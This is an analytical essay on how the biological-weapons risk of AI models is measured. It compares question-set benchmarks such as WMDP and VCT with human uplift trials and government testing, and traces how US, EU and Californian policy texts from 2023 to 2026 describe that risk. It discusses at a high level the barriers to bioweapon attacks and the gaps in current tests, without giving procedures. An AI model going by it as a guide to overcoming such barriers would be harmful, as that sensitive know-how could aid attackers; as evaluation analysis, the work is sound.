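For o1, OpenAI used open-ended troubleshooting questions that the consultancy Gryphon Scientific had collected from virologists and molecular biologists. Gryphon had also helped write the tasks and marking scheme for the GPT-4o study, which had human participants. Both tests therefore drew on some of the same outside expertise, but only testing without participants became routine.

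The Future of Life Institute's 2026 edition notes no mention of a randomized uplift trial "since the release of GPT-5's system card", which leaves it unclear whether that card described one. The edition's detailed list of OpenAI's tests for GPT-5.5 includes no such trial.

OpenAI does not seem to have explained the change. In January 2024 it complained about the cost of security and participants' time, so expense is an obvious possible reason. It may also have thought that specialists probing a model for a few days can learn more than a controlled study of novices can show. It did not give up on human evidence altogether, since it helped with the Active Site trial. Without a stated reason or an internal plan, we can't tell whether OpenAI stopped because it had the question sets or stopped for other reasons and kept using them.

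If question sets did displace the human test here, they were probably private rather than published. OpenAI kept using private tacit-knowledge questions that it had before VCT came out. In that case, cheap automated testing would have replaced people, which could have happened without WMDP or any other public set.

### Government tests and the problem of trust

Published question sets did not stop governments from building closed evaluations. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute has tested leading models since November 2023, four months before WMDP came out. Its US counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has also tested models for biological risk before release. In 2025, both institutes tested early and final versions of o3 and o4-mini.

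It is harder to know what the government institutes found. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 edition lists the subjects of their tests, followed by "No details" for each institute. OpenAI later explained that some evaluators prefer to keep their full findings private, including those from some of the American and British government tests. The British institute published its first analysis of trends only after two years of testing. Hong and colleagues cite that analysis as one of the few earlier sources on hands-on laboratory work, so the institute's work wasn't limited to question sets, though the laboratory studies in those sources were small or short.

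Secrecy in biosecurity testing keeps hazardous material away from people who might misuse it, and it keeps the test answers out of models' training data. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, reports that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older programming competition problems and none of ten recent ones. The model had probably memorized some of the older solutions.

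But when a test is secret, outsiders have to trust whoever runs it. A company that writes, runs and marks its own test might choose questions on which its model looks safe. A government institute has less reason to do that, and OpenAI reports no financial or governance ties to the American or British one. Even so, a reader who sees only the conclusion can't tell whether the tasks were realistic or the testers tried hard enough.

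Truong and colleagues propose keeping a test's questions, answers and scoring rules private while publishing what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it measures it. Their example is the SAT, the American college admissions test, whose makers keep the current questions secret but publish detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict students' college grades. The US standards agency NIST similarly tests companies' face recognition software on images the companies have never seen and publishes the results.

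AI tests are harder to keep secret than exams because the tester usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers. Google DeepMind says it doesn't log or keep what outside testers send, and OpenAI offers the same when technically feasible. A tester still has to trust these promises or run the model on its own machines, which is easy only with open-weight models.

OpenAI already follows part of the proposal with TroubleshootingBench. It keeps the questions private, but says that there are three for each of 52 laboratory protocols and explains how it used experts' scores to set the threshold. From this, readers can tell roughly what the test covers and how hard it is, but not whether people get more done in a laboratory with a model that scores 60% than with one that scores 40%.

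Researchers check whether SAT scores predict college performance by following students to college. Checking whether a biology question set predicts how much a model helps people would require trials in which separate groups use models with different scores. Active Site's trial, the largest so far, can't show whether higher-scoring models helped more, because participants could switch freely between models.

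## 2023 to 2026: how policy came to describe the risk

The main policy texts since 2023 mostly don't reflect the narrow view that a model is dangerous because it gives correct answers, so testing its answers is enough. The two with the most detail on testing list trials with people as well as question sets, and others leave the choice of test open. If question sets had led people to keep that view anywhere, policy would be a likely place to find it, because a developer can replace a question set within months, but governments take much longer to rewrite a law or an official guideline.

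| Text | Tests it names | Harm it describes |
|---|---|---|
| US voluntary commitments, July 2023 | Red-teaming | Lower barriers to getting or using weapons |
| US executive order, October 2023 | Red-teaming, and benchmarks still to be written | Non-experts making or using weapons |
| NIST's draft AI 800-1, January 2025 | Question sets, expert assessment, red-teaming, trials with people | Attackers from lone novices to states overcoming technical and practical barriers |
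| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Benchmarks, red-teaming, trials with people | Attacks or accidents that a model makes easier or worse |
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | "Evaluations", with no method | New ways to make harmful pathogens |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | None | Expert-level help that contributes to mass casualties or huge damage |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Reviews several kinds, requires none | Help with weapons development, limited by practical barriers |

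### The American texts of 2023

In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that people inside and outside each company would red-team major new models. They agreed to look at how a model might lower the barriers to developing, acquiring or using biological, chemical and radiological weapons. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) says that the commitments also recommended a set of benchmark prompts, but the testing commitment is mainly about red-teaming.

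President Biden's October 2023 executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), included both red-teaming and benchmarks. Developers of the most powerful models had to report red-team results to the government, including any on whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. NIST had to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, with biosecurity as one of two examples. The order did not mention trials with people, and the "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations" it called for were much closer to question sets than to the human studies of the time.

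One passage comes close to describing the risk as models answering questions. It required the Energy Department to build tools for evaluating whether models can "generate outputs that may represent" biological, chemical and other threats. The passage predates the WMDP question set by four months, so WMDP can't have been its source.

Other parts of the order dealt with matters that chatbot exams don't cover. The reporting rules applied to most models if training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The order also set up a framework to encourage DNA suppliers to screen what people buy. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, an analysis from a Georgetown University research centre, describes the concern that someone could use specialised biological tools to design new pathogens or get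 past such screening.

### NIST's draft

President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Days earlier, NIST had released a second draft of AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's voluntary guidelines titled *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025).

The draft gives question sets a limited role. It suggests that developers first use automated or otherwise cheap tests to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, then move on to more expensive and precise ones if the results are worrying or inconclusive. An appendix on chemical and biological risks covers question sets, practical requests to the model, expert assessment and uplift studies, including laboratory ones. It says that uplift studies generally show what people could really do more reliably than expert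 assessment does. Its advice on running them includes looking closely at the best performers, because a few very capable people could be a serious risk even if the average gain is small.

This order of testing gets more expensive as question sets saturate. If a cheap test costs *c*, a costly one costs *C*, and *s* is the chance that the cheap one fails to reassure, then

expected cost per model = *c* + *s* · *C*

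Suppose the cheap test costs $1,000 and the expensive one $500,000, both invented figures. The expected cost per model is $51,000 if one model in ten needs the second test, and $501,000 if every model does. Because the guidelines are voluntary, a developer may then add safeguards without running the second test.

The draft also lets a developer compare its model with a better-understood one, as Amazon and Meta later did. In the draft's example, a laboratory study has found that model A gives substantial help with making viruses, and model B does much worse than A on questions about laboratory troubleshooting. The developer might conclude that B's risk is manageable. This has an advantage over comparing only scores, because the study tested model A with people. But B could score well below a dangerous model and still be dangerous. The argument would be stronger if the study had found that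 A gives very little help.

Another suggestion, similar to what Righetti and others later proposed, is for developers that run a laboratory study every year to write question sets about the abilities that proved critical in it. The cheaper question sets would then depend on the laboratory study, so developers would have a reason to keep running both.

### The European code

Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). They can also comply by other means (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks are one of four categories to which companies must pay particular attention, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The code describes this risk as enabling attacks or accidents,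 including by lowering barriers for malicious actors or increasing the damage they could do.

According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the code commit to state-of-the-art evaluations "such as benchmarking, red teaming, and human uplift studies". The code's drafters clearly didn't think question sets were the only way to measure the risk. But the three methods are only examples, so a company can sign without promising to run an uplift study.

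A passage about getting the best performance out of a model also allows developers to rely on question sets. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the passage as requiring testing to match the capabilities of the people who might misuse the model. The examples given are more computing time, different rate limits, added software and tools, further training and better prompts. A developer can do all of these while running a question set, without recruiting anyone, although the requirement could also be read as a reason to recruit people with similar skills.

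### The Action Plan, SB 53 and the international report

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 says less about method. It assigns the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute, to evaluate leading models for national security risks. Its biosecurity section warns that AI could give malicious actors new ways to make pathogens. The section's main proposed remedy is to require institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and check customers.

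California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, and to summarise their assessments when they release a model. One such risk is that a model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical or biological weapon, in an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The law excludes information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, which makes uplift part of the definition. VCT scores are more relevant to uplift than WMDP scores are, because VCT's answers are harder to look up.

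The International AI Safety Report 2026 is a scientific review, so it sets no requirements. It discusses both question sets and studies with people. It warns that pre-release test results don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice, and so comes close to rejecting the idea that a model's risk can be judged by how well it answers questions.

A newer American policy gives benchmarks a more formal role, but for cybersecurity. Under President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". According to the Congressional Research Service, the decision depends on classified benchmarking of cyber capabilities. Developers may then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted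 partners get it. If officials extended this arrangement to biology, an eight-week laboratory trial would not fit within the 30 days.

### WMDP's change of citation

The first version of the WMDP paper opened with Biden's order and its concern that language models could help people develop weapons. Li and colleagues created the test in response to that order, which lasted less than 15 months. The test has outlasted the order, and the paper's current text cites the Action Plan instead.

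This shows how easily a general test of hazardous knowledge can serve different policies. It isn't evidence that WMDP shaped either policy, because the paper cites them and not the other way round. WMDP's creators did hope to influence NIST, and the 2025 draft recommends using tests that need few resources to rule out danger, as they had proposed doing with a low WMDP score. But starting with such a test is an obvious idea that NIST could have had without them.

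### What question sets leave out

The NIST draft divides the obstacles to an attack into technical, operational and motivational ones. Question sets mostly cover the technical ones. Operational obstacles include getting equipment, materials, money and time, and buying from suppliers that check their customers. A model can't supply a laboratory, though it may help someone work out what they need. Motivational obstacles include fear of being caught and the belief that the work is too hard. A model could weaken that belief even with poor advice, and an answer key can't measure that effect.

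Question sets also leave out most hands-on skill, and a lack of that skill was part of the reason so few of Active Site's novices finished. They don't measure what people can do in groups either. Members of a small team can divide the work and catch one another's mistakes, so the NIST draft suggests that uplift studies compare individuals with teams of two or three. RAND's 2024 study used teams, but Active Site's participants worked alone.

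Ackerman and colleagues point out a further problem with averages. A model might fail 75% of the questions about tacit knowledge, while the 25% it gets right add up to fairly complete instructions for one dangerous task. To see how much this matters, suppose that a set covers 100 tasks with five questions each, and that a model helps with a task only if it gets all five right. If its right answers fall at random, the number of tasks it can help with is

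100 × (share of questions right)⁵

If the model answers every question correctly on some tasks and none on the others, the number is 100 times the share.

| Score | Tasks fully answered, right answers at random | Tasks fully answered, right answers bunched |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 0.1 | 25 |
| 75% | about 24 | 75 |

A model that scores 25% could therefore be as useful as one that scores 75%. Real models will be somewhere between the two columns, but an overall score can't show where.

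Ackerman and colleagues also think WMDP concentrates on sophisticated threats. A government might ask a model about advanced techniques, while a small extremist group would probably ask simpler questions about less sophisticated agents. They argue that low-skilled attackers matter because they are more likely to try, have more to gain from a model's help, and can still do a lot of harm. But their questions may look the same as an ordinary beginner's, which makes them hard to test for or block.

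To fix some of these faults, the team organised a new set around the tasks in an attack, including non-biological ones. The pilot covers only bacteria. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run of the pilot's 1,010 prompts on one open model. The prompts require long written answers and have no answer key, so 15 experts judged 942 answers by hand. They rated accuracy and completeness, and estimated how likely a user would be to accept the answer instead of looking elsewhere. Active Site's novices often went wrong in making that choice, which a multiple-choice score doesn't measure.

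The more realistic test is much less convenient. Each expert judged roughly 200 to 400 answers, for a total of 3,000 to 6,000 judgements for a single model. At five minutes each, that would take 250 to 500 hours, yet the test still measures only text. The team chose prompts that ordinary search tools can't answer well, but it did not compare people with and without the model.

Specialised biological tools are another gap. In a comment on the NIST draft, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) defined biological AI models as ones that help to analyse, predict or generate biological sequences, structures or functions. The draft mostly leaves them out because they need other kinds of test. They usually need an expert user, but this is less of an obstacle if an AI agent can operate them for a beginner.

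In the RAND report *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested this with seven leading models. They first asked the models which tool would suit a given purpose. On plain questions about what tools do, many models scored around 80%, even when they had to name a tool without a list of options. All of them did worse when the question described a realistic design problem, and models that run on their developers' servers often refused to answer.

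Next, the models had to use two real tools, one that predicts how viruses escape immunity and one that designs proteins. Most could do the exercises only some of the time, and they often failed because they mishandled data or made errors while working on their own. Giving them more biological information did not reliably help. This suggests that a test of biological knowledge would be a poor guide to how well an agent can use such tools. But the exercises were simple, and the researchers did no laboratory work and did not check whether the protein designs would work.

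Developers had noticed this gap earlier. Lee and colleagues cite an OpenAI test from the time of o1 in which a specially trained version of GPT-4o completed a task using AlphaFold, a tool that predicts protein shapes, in 10% of attempts. The other models, including o1, never completed it.

Chemistry gets little attention. It makes up about 11% of WMDP, and VCT leaves it out. Question sets are probably not the main reason, because Anthropic's expert testing of Mythos 5.1 also covered little chemistry. The NIST draft's appendix is about chemical and biological risks, but most of its example tests involve viruses or DNA.

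### Older threat models and cheaper tests

Policy texts often describe the danger as knowledge reaching people who lack it. The simplest explanation is that this description came from threat models older than the question sets. The 2023 commitments were already about lower barriers, and Biden's order and the MIT classroom exercise, both from the same year, were already about non-experts. Companies' later thresholds use similar language. If Ackerman and colleagues are right that WMDP leans towards sophisticated threats, a policy modelled on it would probably have paid less attention to novices.

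This explanation seems right about the wording, but broad wording can still lead to narrow practice. Suppose that a rule accepts any test in a list and that a developer wants only to comply, as cheaply as possible. It will choose

the test with the lowest cost among those that the rule accepts

If a regulator accepts a $1,000 question set on its own, adding a $500,000 trial to the list of accepted tests doesn't change what developers must do. The regulator would have to stop accepting question sets alone, or require a conclusion that question sets can't support. Biden's order had a similar weakness. It defined red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", usually but not always by a dedicated team, and a developer could argue that running a question set qualifies.

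Laws that refer to best practice may also favour question sets. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices, and much of the newest guidance is about automated tests. NIST took comments on a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* until March 2026. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) does not cover red-teaming or tests of AI agents, and refers readers elsewhere for advice on agents. The European Commission's research centre has published an outside study by Vanschoren (2025), *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*. If a law refers to best practice, and best practice is most detailed for question sets, developers will find it easiest to comply by running question sets. This could happen even if no lawmaker thinks that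 a question set measures the whole risk.

Question sets were already common in model reports by June 2025, before the European code, the Action Plan or SB 53 existed. Those texts can't have caused the practice, though they could make it last. Some developers also do more than run question sets. Anthropic, for example, ran trials with people before any of the three texts came out.

The European code is the best place to look for such an effect, because it names human trials and is backed by a regulator. The Commission could accept scores from a company that has run no other tests, or it could require evidence of what people can do with the model. Its powers to enforce the rules began only in August 2026.
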